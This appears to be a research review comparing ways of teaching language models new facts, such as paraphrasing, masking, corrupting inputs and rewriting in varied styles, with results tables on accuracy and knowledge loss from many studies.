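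The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the original facts alone and then on one to five paraphrases of each. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase but began to level off at around three. With all five, the model answered 81.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with none before training. Each added paraphrase also made the training set larger, so this experiment, unlike the comparison with a fixed number of documents, doesn't separate the effect of new wording from that of repeated exposure.

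The number of paraphrases needed seems to depend on what is being paraphrased, so three is not a general answer. Ovadia and colleagues also had a model rewrite whole documents 100 times, using ten instructions to vary the style, and trained Llama on the results. Llama then answered only 17.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 4.2 per cent after training on the raw documents. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, answered 9.4 per cent after training on the raw documents, 13.3 per cent after training on the rewritten ones, and 86.2 per cent with the single-fact method.

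A handful of paraphrases of isolated facts worked much better than a hundred rewrites of the documents containing those facts. This fits the explanation from the biography experiments. A rewritten financial report may still put the revenue figure after the same heading and neighbouring figures, and the company's name may be paragraphs away. A single fact stated with the company's name gives the model fewer other clues to associate with the figure. But the single-fact texts were also written like answers to a user's request, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from that format.

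Rewriting whole documents did not reliably improve accuracy on real facts either. On questions about obscure Wikipedia subjects, it raised Llama's accuracy from 40.5 to 49.2 per cent but Phi-4's only from 31.8 to 32.7. On questions that draw on several news articles, Llama did slightly worse after training on the rewritten articles than on the originals.

### The same comparison in pre-training

Some experiments that add new facts during pre-training find little difference between copies and paraphrases. Chang and colleagues resumed pre-training OLMo, an open model whose larger version has 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects into the data. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. They then continued ordinary pre-training while tracking the probability the model assigned to the correct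 completions.

Training on copies of a text produced larger immediate gains than training on paraphrases, even on reworded sentences and on statements that combined facts from a passage. But the model lost those gains faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had similar results. Paraphrases nearly closed the gap between the model's performance on the original sentences and on reworded ones, so its knowledge depended less on exact wording, though it didn't know more overall.

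Chang and colleagues measure forgetting with *R*, the share of the gain in log probability that remains *t* steps after its peak. Between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂, *R* falls by about *a* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁), so a larger *a* means faster forgetting. A model from early in pre-training forgot more slowly after training on paraphrases than on copies, with an *a* of 0.20 versus 0.26 for the original sentences and 0.20 versus 0.24 for reworded ones. But a model from late in pre-training forgot reworded sentences equally fast under both methods, and it forgot combined facts faster after paraphrases.

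These results conflict less with the chatbot experiments than they appear to. A model that sees a passage ten times at wide intervals may still learn something from each copy because the passage stays unfamiliar, whereas 300 copies in a small fine-tuning set make it too familiar for each copy to add anything. The measures also differ, since a correct completion can become much more probable without becoming the model's answer.

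The studies also differ in batch size, the number of texts a model processes before each update of its weights. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that paraphrases help at smaller batch sizes but less at larger ones. Chang and colleagues' main experiments used batches of 2,048, whereas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 with batches of 8 and Ovadia and colleagues used 4. Fine-tuning on a small set of new facts usually involves small batches, so paraphrases should help.

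Lee and colleagues used 36 real documents that their models had not seen, including computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating each document with cycling through the document and nine paraphrases, keeping the number of tokens equal. In a run that followed the original pre-training set-up of a 7-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice accuracy on stated facts rose from 34.3 per cent to 37.2 with repetition and 37.5 with paraphrases. On questions that required an inference, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with repetition and 41.7 with paraphrases. The factual questions closely follow the original sentences, which probably favours repetition.

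Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a much larger model with a trillion parameters, includes a similar comparison. It compares three ways of training an early version of the model on Wikipedia text by their accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39% |
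| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.94% |

Ten rephrasings gave the best result, a gain of 5.2 points, but a single rephrasing repeated ten times already gained 3.6. If that condition left out the original text, as the description suggests, the model saw no more variety than in ten passes over the original, so much of the benefit might come from the rewritten text being easier to learn from. The rephrasing instructions also asked for varied styles and perspectives, so comparing one version with ten doesn't test paraphrase alone. When Kimi Team extended the method to other large collections of text, they rephrased each at most twice.

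### Invented answers and lost knowledge

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can damage its recall of old ones, even when the training text is varied. Zucchet and colleagues trained their small model on one population of invented people and then fine-tuned it on another. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, its recall of the original people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. The researchers used the kind of text that makes new facts easiest to extract, never repeating a biography and always varying the wording and order.

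Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on, changed very little throughout. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main effects in a tiny network without attention. They conclude that the new facts mostly corrupt the stored associations and that the means of looking them up remains intact.

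The model also gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, before fine-tuning began. It started doing this as soon as it had learned facts about the people in its training data. It was less confident about new people than about those it had learned about, but much more confident than it should have been when guessing. Fine-tuning first had to undo these guesses, and the model lost some of its old knowledge in the meantime.

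Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested more directly whether paraphrases reduce the damage. They used LoRA to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on up to 3,000 question-answer pairs that it had got wrong, with zero, one or ten paraphrases of each question. Before and after training, they asked the model roughly 21,000 questions under ten prompts and sorted the facts by whether it always, sometimes or never got them right. The table gives the rate at which facts dropped into a lower category.

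| New facts | No paraphrases | One per fact | Ten per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.154 | 0.187 |
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.204 |
| 500 | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.250 |
| 3,000 | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.253 |

Adding one paraphrase per fact made no consistent difference, and adding ten made the losses worse in every case but one. The paraphrases themselves may not be the cause, because adding ten per fact also meant eleven times as many training examples in each pass. Ten paraphrases per fact also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but models trained with paraphrases did better than those trained without them on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

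Training on even a few new facts changed how the model answered. Before training, it declined to answer 15 per cent of the questions. After training on one new fact without paraphrases, it declined less than a quarter as often, and after ten it never declined. Models trained on ten facts also tended to give the same few answers repeatedly. One of these, the French town of Alençon, appeared 9,393 times.

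Ovadia and colleagues found a similar pattern on general tests. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 77.6 to 65.5 per cent after training on raw news articles, and to 69.6 per cent after training on rewritten ones. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score fell from 33.6 to about 22 per cent in both cases. Their single-fact method kept both scores close to or above the original, possibly because it mixed general instruction data with the new facts instead of adding that data in a separate stage afterwards.

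When the model had many new facts to learn, mixing in facts it already knew protected its old knowledge better than paraphrases did, but slowed learning. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the rate of knowledge loss fell to 0.149, the lowest for that number of new facts. The model then answered only 48 per cent of the new questions correctly, compared with 98 per cent after training on the new facts alone.

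## Whether paraphrases are needed, or some other variety will do

A model may need training on many wordings of a fact before it can connect the fact to a new wording. Or paraphrases may help only because they stop the model from relying on the exact words that come before the fact. In that case, other ways of preventing that reliance should also work, without rewording. The results of the biography and chatbot experiments fit either explanation. Several newer methods help distinguish the two because they vary the training input without rewording it.

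### Noise, layout and flat minima

Latent paraphrasing (LaPael), a 2024 method, leaves the text unchanged and adds learned noise to the model's hidden states during training. It did better than plain fine-tuning on question-answering tests, and adding real paraphrases improved the results further. But the noise is meant to imitate the effect of a paraphrase inside the network, so this success is only weak evidence about whether new wordings matter.

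Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, changed only the layout of the text, by putting it in quotation marks, asterisks or brackets, indenting it, or inserting extra spaces at random. They combined this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At each step, the training program computes the gradient *g*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights θ a small distance ρ in that direction. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original ones. In effect, it minimises *L*(θ + ρ*g*/‖*g*‖) instead of *L*(θ).

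The researchers trained two pre-trained models on 1,000 invented biographies, each with five attributes, and used the same number of training steps in every condition. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Training text | Qwen 2 (1.5B), before questions | After | LLaMA 2 (7B), before questions | After |
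|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 7.1% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| One wording, layout changes and SAM | 43.2% | 57.9% | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| Three wordings | 24.9% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 94.2% |
| Three wordings, layout changes and SAM | 74.9% | 75.3% | 89.2% | 98.4% |

Before the models were trained on questions, a single wording with layout changes and SAM worked better than three wordings. Layout changes alone brought Qwen to 24.3 per cent, about the same as the paraphrases, and SAM alone brought it to 19.7. This supports the idea that the wording matters less than the variety. But most of the advantage over plain text disappeared once the models had practised answering questions. The models trained on plain text had evidently stored many more facts than they could produce at first, so the early gains came largely from making stored facts easier to recall.

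Not every kind of variety helps. When Zhu and colleagues inserted, deleted and swapped words at random, Qwen's score fell from 7.1 per cent to zero. These edits also change the text the model learns to predict, including the facts.

### Corrupting the input but not the target

Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, avoid this problem by corrupting only what the model reads. Their method replaces some earlier tokens with random tokens or a mask symbol, but the model still has to predict the original next token. For example, the model might have to predict "Torvik" after "Ilsa Brenn is irrigation mayor of". The replacements change on every pass. The new loss equals the plain loss plus the average increase caused by corruption, so training penalises predictions that depend on an exact run of preceding words.

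Replacing 15 to 30 per cent of the tokens worked best. At 30 per cent, a given five-token phrase stays intact only about one time in six, so the model can't rely on it. But the name is as likely to be corrupted as anything else. Corruption therefore makes every clue somewhat unreliable, and the model does better if it uses several of them, whereas shuffling a biography leaves the name as the one reliable clue.

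The main tests used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and four collections of text: two technical manuals, Wikipedia articles on obscure subjects, and text about the invented companies from Ovadia and colleagues' work. Average accuracy was 13.8 per cent before training, 17.6 after plain training and 27.7 after training with random replacements. Using a second model to choose plausible replacements, or masking only keywords, did worse on average than random replacement.

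The comparison with paraphrasing used the invented companies.

| Training text | Plain training | With corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 13.6% | 27.6% |
| Tenfold rephrasing | 27.4% | 43.4% |
| Tenfold generated text about how the entities in the documents are related | 36.1% | 53.1% |

Corrupting the original documents gave about the same accuracy as rephrasing them, with roughly 15 per cent of the computation. But the two methods together did much better than either alone, and their gains roughly added up. The gains should overlap if both methods only weakened the same shortcut. Paraphrases may therefore contribute something else, such as links between the fact and new phrases. Alternatively, each method may have removed only part of the shortcut. Pulivarthi and colleagues conclude that corruption does not fully replace paraphrasing.

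Their results with other models are weaker. With masked inputs, average accuracy rose only from 17.8 to 19.9 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 13.9 to 14.8 for Llama 2. On the Wikipedia questions, Llama 2 did worse than after plain training. Even Mistral's best score on the companies is well below the 81.8 per cent that Ovadia and colleagues' single-fact method reached with a different model.

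### Learning from masked text

Diffusion language models provide the best evidence that a model can learn new facts without paraphrases. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Training masks a randomly chosen share of the tokens and computes the loss only on those, so one text produces many different prediction tasks. The model may have to predict an employer from a name on one pass and from a birthplace and a job title on the next. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports that diffusion models also make better use of repeated data than ordinary ones when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

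In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) compared LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, with ordinary models. The three datasets were 60 sentences linking an invented name to a description (half put the name first), 100 invented biographies, and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. All paraphrases used for the figures below kept the information in its original order.

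They also devised masked fine-tuning for ordinary models. The prompt contains the document with 5 to 95 per cent of its tokens masked and an instruction to restore it. The training target is the complete original. The table shows the average share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. All the questions run in the same direction as the training text.

| Model and training | Name first | Description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
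|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), plain | 37.4% | 1.7% | 12.1% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1, plain, with paraphrases | 91.0% | 92.5% | 96.2% | 68.5% |
| LLaDA | 87.3% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| LLaDA, with paraphrases | 96.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1, masked | 65.8% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1, masked, with paraphrases | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 90.5% |

LLaDA did well without paraphrases, and so did Llama after masked fine-tuning, except when the name came first. The diffusion architecture is therefore not essential. Plain Llama's low scores weren't caused by too little training, because the researchers trained long enough for accuracy to peak and reported the best point in each run. Without paraphrases, plain Llama's accuracy rose briefly and then fell as it overfitted.

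Training without paraphrases sometimes worked. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 96.6 per cent on sentences with the name first and 67.6 per cent on Wikipedia, where paraphrases added less than four points. On the biographies, it scored 35.7 per cent without paraphrases and 95.6 per cent with them.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model needs many wordings, because masking adds none. But they don't fit the simplest version of the other explanation either. In masked fine-tuning, the model restores the document from the beginning, so the exact preceding words are still there when it predicts each fact. The prompt also shows scattered pieces of the document, including later ones. When Pan and colleagues replaced the masked document in the prompt with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of plain fine-tuning, so irrelevant variation in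 front of an intact text didn't help. Useful variation seems to change which relevant clues the model has.

The model also has to supply something that it can't copy from the prompt. Masked fine-tuning failed completely when the prompt contained the document with nothing masked. The need to supply missing information may explain a result in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, which compares training tasks built on the same facts. Models retained 48 per cent of the facts after training on questions and fill-in-the-blank exercises, but only 17 per cent after translation and 20 per cent after converting text into a structured data format. In translation, the fact is already in the prompt, so the model can do the task without storing it.

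Allen-Zhu and Li found that a BERT-like model, which also learns from masked text, struggled with several biographical attributes. BERT masks a fixed share of the text, usually about 15 per cent, which leaves most of the neighbouring clues visible. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, fixed shares of 50 and 75 per cent worked about as well as randomly chosen ones, but results varied a lot with the share. Heavier masking probably helps because it more often hides the neighbouring facts along with the answer.

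### Rote learning followed by a few examples

Paraphrases, masks and noise all vary the text while the model is learning the fact. Wu and colleagues instead had models learn every fact by rote, then added meaningful wording for only some of them. This more directly challenges the claim that each fact needs paraphrases.

The rote strings looked like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is the meaningless token for one of five relations. In the second phase, the model trained on natural prompts for some of the pairs, with the loss computed only on the answer. The test used ten other prompts.

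Training on a single natural wording for half of the facts raised accuracy on the test prompts from 36 to 76 per cent. Ten natural wordings raised it to 91 per cent, so varied wording still helped, but the other half of the facts needed no natural wordings of their own. After the model had memorised 100 books and their authors, eight passes over just one fact in one wording brought accuracy on the test prompts to about 75 per cent.

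Control experiments suggest that [X] works as a placeholder for the relation. When the researchers trained on bare pairs of names without it, the second phase didn't improve accuracy on new wordings. When they replaced [X] with an ordinary sentence and used a different sentence in the second phase, accuracy on new wordings fell after that phase. A token with no meaning may be easier for the model to reinterpret. The second phase also made the hidden state at [X] more similar to the hidden states of related prompts, but not unrelated ones.

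The rise in accuracy from 36 to 76 per cent probably overstates how well the models learned the relations. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the generated text. When the prompt gave a name and then asked about the weather or the reader's weekend plans, the trained answer appeared 26 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent before the second phase. On relevant prompts with new wordings, the average probability of the right answer was only 0.18. When choosing among 100 options, the model was right 57 per cent of the time, up from 35. The gains on these stricter measures are still substantial, but smaller than the rise in accuracy. Recall also depended on the spelling of the names. The model could answer prompts in German or Chinese that kept the English names, but not when the names were translated too.

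### Why rote learning fails in some experiments and not others

The models in these experiments differ in whether they had general pre-training and whether they trained on questions or natural prompts after learning the facts. The table compares results from text with no variation.

| Experiment | General pre-training | Before questions or prompts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, biographies, 124M | No | not given | 9.7% |
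| Pan and colleagues, biographies, 8B | Yes | 12.1% | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues, biographies, 1.5B | Yes | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, biographies, 7B | Yes | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, pairs of names, 1.5B | Yes | 36% | 76% |

Neither practice with questions nor pre-training on a vast amount of text seems to be enough on its own. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models had plenty of practice with questions but no earlier knowledge of how texts describe people, and they failed. Pan and colleagues' Llama had the pre-training and could already answer questions in general, but it had no practice with questions about the new material, and it mostly failed too. LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters had both, and it answered nearly nine in ten questions after seeing the material in a single wording.

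That last result also bears on the shortcut through neighbouring facts. Zhu and colleagues' biographies name the person only in the first sentence and then list the other attributes in a fixed order, so the model could have relied on the same misleading clues as in the original experiment. Pre-training apparently helps a model store the link to the name anyway. The smaller number of people, 1,000 instead of 100,000, may also have helped. Larger models did better in the tests, but Zhu and colleagues compared two different model families, so size may not be the reason.

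The chatbot experiments are harder to explain, because GPT-3 had extensive pre-training and, in some runs, demonstrations of other chatbots, yet gained almost nothing from identical copies. The content of the additional training may explain this. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, one example of a book and its author shows the model how to use every other fact of that kind, while a demonstration of a chatbot replying in French shows much less about a chatbot that gives calling codes. GPT-3 also had to act on the descriptions, not just answer questions about them.

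So extraction does not strictly require paraphrases of every fact, at least in a pre-trained model. In some two-hop experiments, models have also combined facts learned without paraphrases with facts they already knew. For harder tasks, paraphrases are not always enough. *Enhancing Knowledge Injection with Surrounding Backgrounds in Continual Training LLMs* tested models on six tasks, from direct recall to simulated scenarios, and found that rewrites which add no new meaning only led models to spuriously memorise words that occur together.

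## Varying style and genre, and how far the gain scales

Rewording a text produces a limited number of distinct versions. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, accuracy began to level off at around three paraphrases of a single fact. Varying the style, such as by turning the text into a lesson or a case study, makes many more versions possible. Style variation usually works better than rewording at an equal number of training tokens, but the advantage was about 4 percentage points in one experiment and about 40 in another.

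### Seven ways to rewrite a passage

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method of this kind in *SPA*. A language model rewrites each source text many times using seven fixed prompts, each supplying about a seventh of the training tokens. The researchers based the prompts on studies of how people learn. To measure each prompt's contribution, they also trained models on one prompt's output at a time, using about 22 million tokens for each, and tested them with questions about short Wikipedia passages.

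| Prompt | What it asks for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Key concepts | The main concepts, each explained in detail | 78.95% |
| Mind map | An outline of the concepts and their relationships | 81.93% |
| Implications | Direct and indirect consequences of the text | 85.52% |
| Critical thinking | Questions that compare, justify or evaluate, with answers | 84.70% |
| Case study | A formal case study | 83.57% |
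| Discussion | A conversation between two readers | 84.29% |
| Teacher | A step-by-step explanation for students | 83.68% |
| All seven | | 87.68% |

Training on text from all seven prompts scored 2.2 points higher than using the best single prompt for the same number of tokens, so mixing genres seems to help. But implications and critical-thinking questions together reached 88.19 per cent without the other five. Adding discussions, which did well alone, to those two lowered the score to 85.01 per cent. Given such swings, a difference of a point or two between training sets may be noise. On a different benchmark, the best pair did slightly worse than the full set.

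### The methods it competes with

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called EntiGraph. A model first lists the people, places, objects and concepts in a document, then writes about how pairs and triplets of them are related. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets, so the method can keep producing new text without relying on the model to think of new angles.

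In Active Reading, a method from *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes ways to study a particular document and then applies each one. For a document about a historical period, the model might put the events on a timeline. Its proposals also include paraphrases, quizzes and concept maps. In one version, the prompt describes the kind of test to expect.

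SEAL trains the generator itself by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive a high reward. According to Tang and colleagues, the generator writes training text from an implications prompt, a target model trains on that text, and the generator's reward is the target's accuracy on questions about the source. Unlike EntiGraph and SPA, SEAL therefore needs test questions in advance.

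### Results at equal numbers of tokens

Tang and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks, testing the trained models without access to the source texts. From SQuAD, they used 200 short Wikipedia passages and questions whose answers appear word for word in them. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and stories, which average about 5,000 tokens. MultiHop-RAG has questions that require information from several of its 609 articles. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on SQuAD, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on QuALITY, and both on MultiHop-RAG.

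| Training text | SQuAD (120M tokens) | QuALITY (455M) | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen (15M) | MultiHop-RAG, Llama (15M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.31% | 39.27% | 60.91% | 73.16% |
| Rephrase | 86.86% | – | – | – |
| QA | 89.63% | 52.33% | – | – |
| SEAL | 74.23% | – | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.22% | 85.42% | 84.31% |
| Active Reading | 90.25% | 51.75% | 83.33% | 84.44% |
| SPA | 91.27% | 57.03% | 86.64% | 88.36% |

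SPA scored highest in every column, but in three of the four it led the next method by only about a point. The EntiGraph figure for QuALITY comes from Yang and colleagues' paper, which used a stronger model to generate the text. When Tang and colleagues trained their own models on that text, they got 54.50 or 55.64 per cent, depending on the training code.

Plain rephrasing appears only in the SQuAD column, where it accounts for 56 of the 60 points SPA gained. Varying genre could add little more, because the same Qwen model scored 91.38 per cent even with the passages in its prompt.

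Lin and colleagues found a much larger gap when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia articles and tested it on obscure facts from them. They generated about 4 billion words of training text with each method. The model answered 15.9 per cent of the questions correctly after training on the original articles, 25.7 per cent with paraphrases, 47.9 per cent with question-answer pairs, and 63.3 per cent with Active Reading. The last score rose to 66.3 per cent when the generator was given a description of the test, about the same as the model scored without this training but with the articles in its prompt.

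Rephrasing may have done so much better on SQuAD because its passages are short. They average about 150 tokens, so a rewritten passage keeps every fact close to its subject. A rewritten encyclopedia article, like the rewritten financial reports, can leave a figure far from the name it belongs to. A quiz or a timeline is more likely to put the two together. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but Lin and colleagues ruled out a simpler one, that the paraphrases left out the answers. They checked the generated text for 100 questions and found that every method eventually covered most of the answers. Question-answer pairs covered the most, but the model learned less from them than from Active Reading.

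### Style variation or added inference

These experiments can't separate the effect of style from the effect of added inferences. Prompts for implications and critical-thinking questions call for a new genre and new conclusions at the same time, and EntiGraph's prompts call for a description of how two things are related even if the source never mentions them together. Implications and critical-thinking questions were also the two best prompts when used alone, which might mean the inferences helped.

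But a prompt's name doesn't reliably describe what a model writes in response. Tang and colleagues print an example based on a SQuAD passage about Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno, California. Almost all of the eight "implications" restate facts from the passage, such as who designed the local golf course. The critical-thinking answers do include inferences, such as that population growth may have led to the recent building of new homes. The key-concepts text adds that Fresno is the fifth-largest city in California, which the passage doesn't mention, despite an instruction meant to keep the generator to the source.

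On SQuAD, the answers are in the passages, so added conclusions should matter little, and SPA's small lead over rephrasing probably comes mostly from style. Conclusions could matter much more on QuALITY and MultiHop-RAG, but Tang and colleagues did not test plain rephrasing there. Separating the effects of style and added conclusions would require comparing texts of the same genres and length, with and without added conclusions.

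Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical model of EntiGraph in which all of the gain comes from inference. It assumes that a language model memorises the relations stated in its training text and never generalises beyond them. The source states each possible relation between two of *V* items with probability *p* = λ/*V*, so each item has about λ stated relations. Each generated text takes a random pair of items and looks for a chain of stated relations from one to the other. If there is one, the text states how the first item is related to every item along the chain. After *t* texts, the share of all relations that the model knows is roughly

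*p* + *C* × (1 − Σ μ(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ),

where *C* is the share of pairs that a chain connects, and μ(*k*) is the proportion of those pairs that each new text has a chance *a*ₖ of adding. With λ = 2, for example, *C* is about 0.63, so the model never learns the other 37 per cent of relations however much text it gets. Accuracy in this model first grows in proportion to the amount of text, then with its logarithm, and finally levels off.

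This formula closely fits EntiGraph's results on QuALITY, but the fit is weak evidence that inference is responsible, because many processes with diminishing returns produce a similar curve and the formula has several adjustable parameters.

### How far more text helps

In the SQuAD experiments, accuracy was 58.2 per cent with five generated samples per passage, the number SEAL uses, and 70.74 per cent with 27. Tang and colleagues went up to 3,200 samples per passage, about 4,000 times as much text as the original passages. At that scale, going from 22 million to 120 million tokens raised SPA's accuracy by only 3.6 points, though accuracy was also close to what the model could achieve with the passages in its prompt.

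On QuALITY, Yang and colleagues found that the model's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of EntiGraph text it was trained on, so each doubling added about the same number of points. At 455 million tokens, accuracy had risen from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent. Training on the original texts alone lowered it. Accuracy rose more slowly with paraphrases than with EntiGraph text, but the researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens, so their experiment doesn't show how the two would compare at 455 million.

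Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, went further, using up to 700 million tokens of synthetic text for QuALITY. Rephrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading and question-answer pairs all showed diminishing returns, even when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the text. All four also left the model less accurate than the original model with document lookup (RAG).

When Lin and colleagues expanded their set of articles to 4 and then 16 times its original size, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate, which makes each update to the weights larger, and mixing in much more ordinary pre-training text. They then generated a trillion tokens from the whole of Wikipedia and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on SimpleQA rose from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent, above the 17.1 per cent of a 405-billion-parameter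 Llama model but still far below the 66 per cent reached on a subset of the benchmark after training only on the relevant articles.

### Whether diverse text is better text

SEAL did better than the other methods with very little text but soon stopped improving, and at 120 million tokens it was well behind plain rephrasing. To find out why, Tang and colleagues compressed samples of each method's output with an ordinary file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more. SEAL's text shrank by a factor of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for question-answer pairs, 5.1 for rephrasing, 4.4 for SPA and 4.2 for Active Reading.

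Tang and colleagues call this diversity collapse and suggest that repeatedly training a generator on selected outputs narrows it to a few patterns. The reward probably encourages this, because it is based on how well a small amount of text teaches a model. A generator that already produces one effective pattern gets no extra reward for varying its output over thousands of samples.

Diversity is a poor guide to which of the other methods works best. On SQuAD, question-answer pairs were more repetitive than paraphrases but led to higher accuracy. On QuALITY, Active Reading produced the most varied text and the lowest score. For five QuALITY documents, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the output of each study strategy. Many of Active Reading's strategies helped little, and some made the model worse.

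Han and colleagues measured diversity in two other ways. They measured variety of wording by the share of four-word sequences that are unique. They measured variety of meaning with the Vendi score, which represents each text as a list of numbers, compares every pair of texts, and estimates roughly how many distinct texts the collection amounts to. Han and colleagues found that Active Reading produced documents that varied in style but repeated the same topics. They therefore told the generator to focus each document on a particular question, a technique they call Focal Rewriting. This increased both kinds of diversity, and accuracy also rose faster as they added text.

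Using a 70-billion-parameter generator instead of an 8-billion-parameter one raised the accuracy of models trained on the generated documents, even though the documents were no more diverse. Mixing rephrased, EntiGraph and Active Reading documents gave almost no improvement over Active Reading alone. More variety can help when a method produces repetitive text, but the quality of the text matters too.

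### Combining documents with questions

An even mix of Active Reading documents and question-answer pairs worked much better than either alone. In five of six comparisons, this mix with Focal Rewriting did better than document retrieval. The benchmarks included LongHealth, on medical documents, and FinanceBench, on company filings.

| Benchmark | Model | Trained, no lookup | Untrained, with lookup | Trained, with lookup |
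|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 (8B) | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

The trained models, unlike the models using lookup, had also practised answering questions, so the difference may not come entirely from knowledge of the documents. Han and colleagues found that a model trained on QuALITY documents did better on QuALITY when its training also included questions about the unrelated medical documents, which suggests that practice matters. Questions about the QuALITY documents helped more, so they also seem to teach facts.

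The answers in this training data included short explanations, and training on answers without them gave poor results, so some of the benefit may come from the written reasoning rather than the question format. The explanations could also be why question-answer pairs did better than Active Reading when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own training text. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with short answers.

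Larger models needed less generated text to match lookup on QuALITY. According to curves fitted to the results, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters needs about 102 times as much text as the source contains, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much.

### What the training format changes

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) tested formats more systematically. They fine-tuned almost 700 versions of two Gemini 1.5 models, mostly on invented facts about people, species, companies and other subjects. The formats were question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopedia-style articles, and reasoning problems whose worked answers use the fact along the way. Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly all five times when given the facts in its prompt.

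Question-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except reasoning. Models trained on them even filled in blanks in articles better than models trained on articles did. Articles were among the worst formats, especially for direct questions. The surrounding facts may be the reason, as in the biography experiments. For example, one training article gives the number of valleys where a shrub grows among more than a dozen other figures.

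Training on the worked reasoning problems led to the best scores on reasoning tests but poor scores on direct questions. Reasoning scores were low with every format, even when the model could answer direct questions about the same facts.

Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the number, for example giving 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training text in proportion. In a separate experiment, they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024. After 40 passes, it correctly answered only 11 per cent of questions about them.

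*Data Doping or True Intelligence?* shows that the advantage of a good format can be fairly narrow. Its 48 per cent average is for training on questions alone, but the five models in its main table average 53 per cent. The researchers also had people write broader questions that required a model to apply the facts.

| Training task | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 53% | 24% |
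| Filling in blanks | 34% | 15% |
| Translation | 16% | 12% |
| Conversion to structured data | 20% | 16% |

Averaged over the same five models, training on questions beat training on text converted to structured data by 33 points on direct questions, but by only about 9 on broader ones. Most of the advantage was therefore on the kind of question the models were trained on.

### Brazilian clinical guidelines

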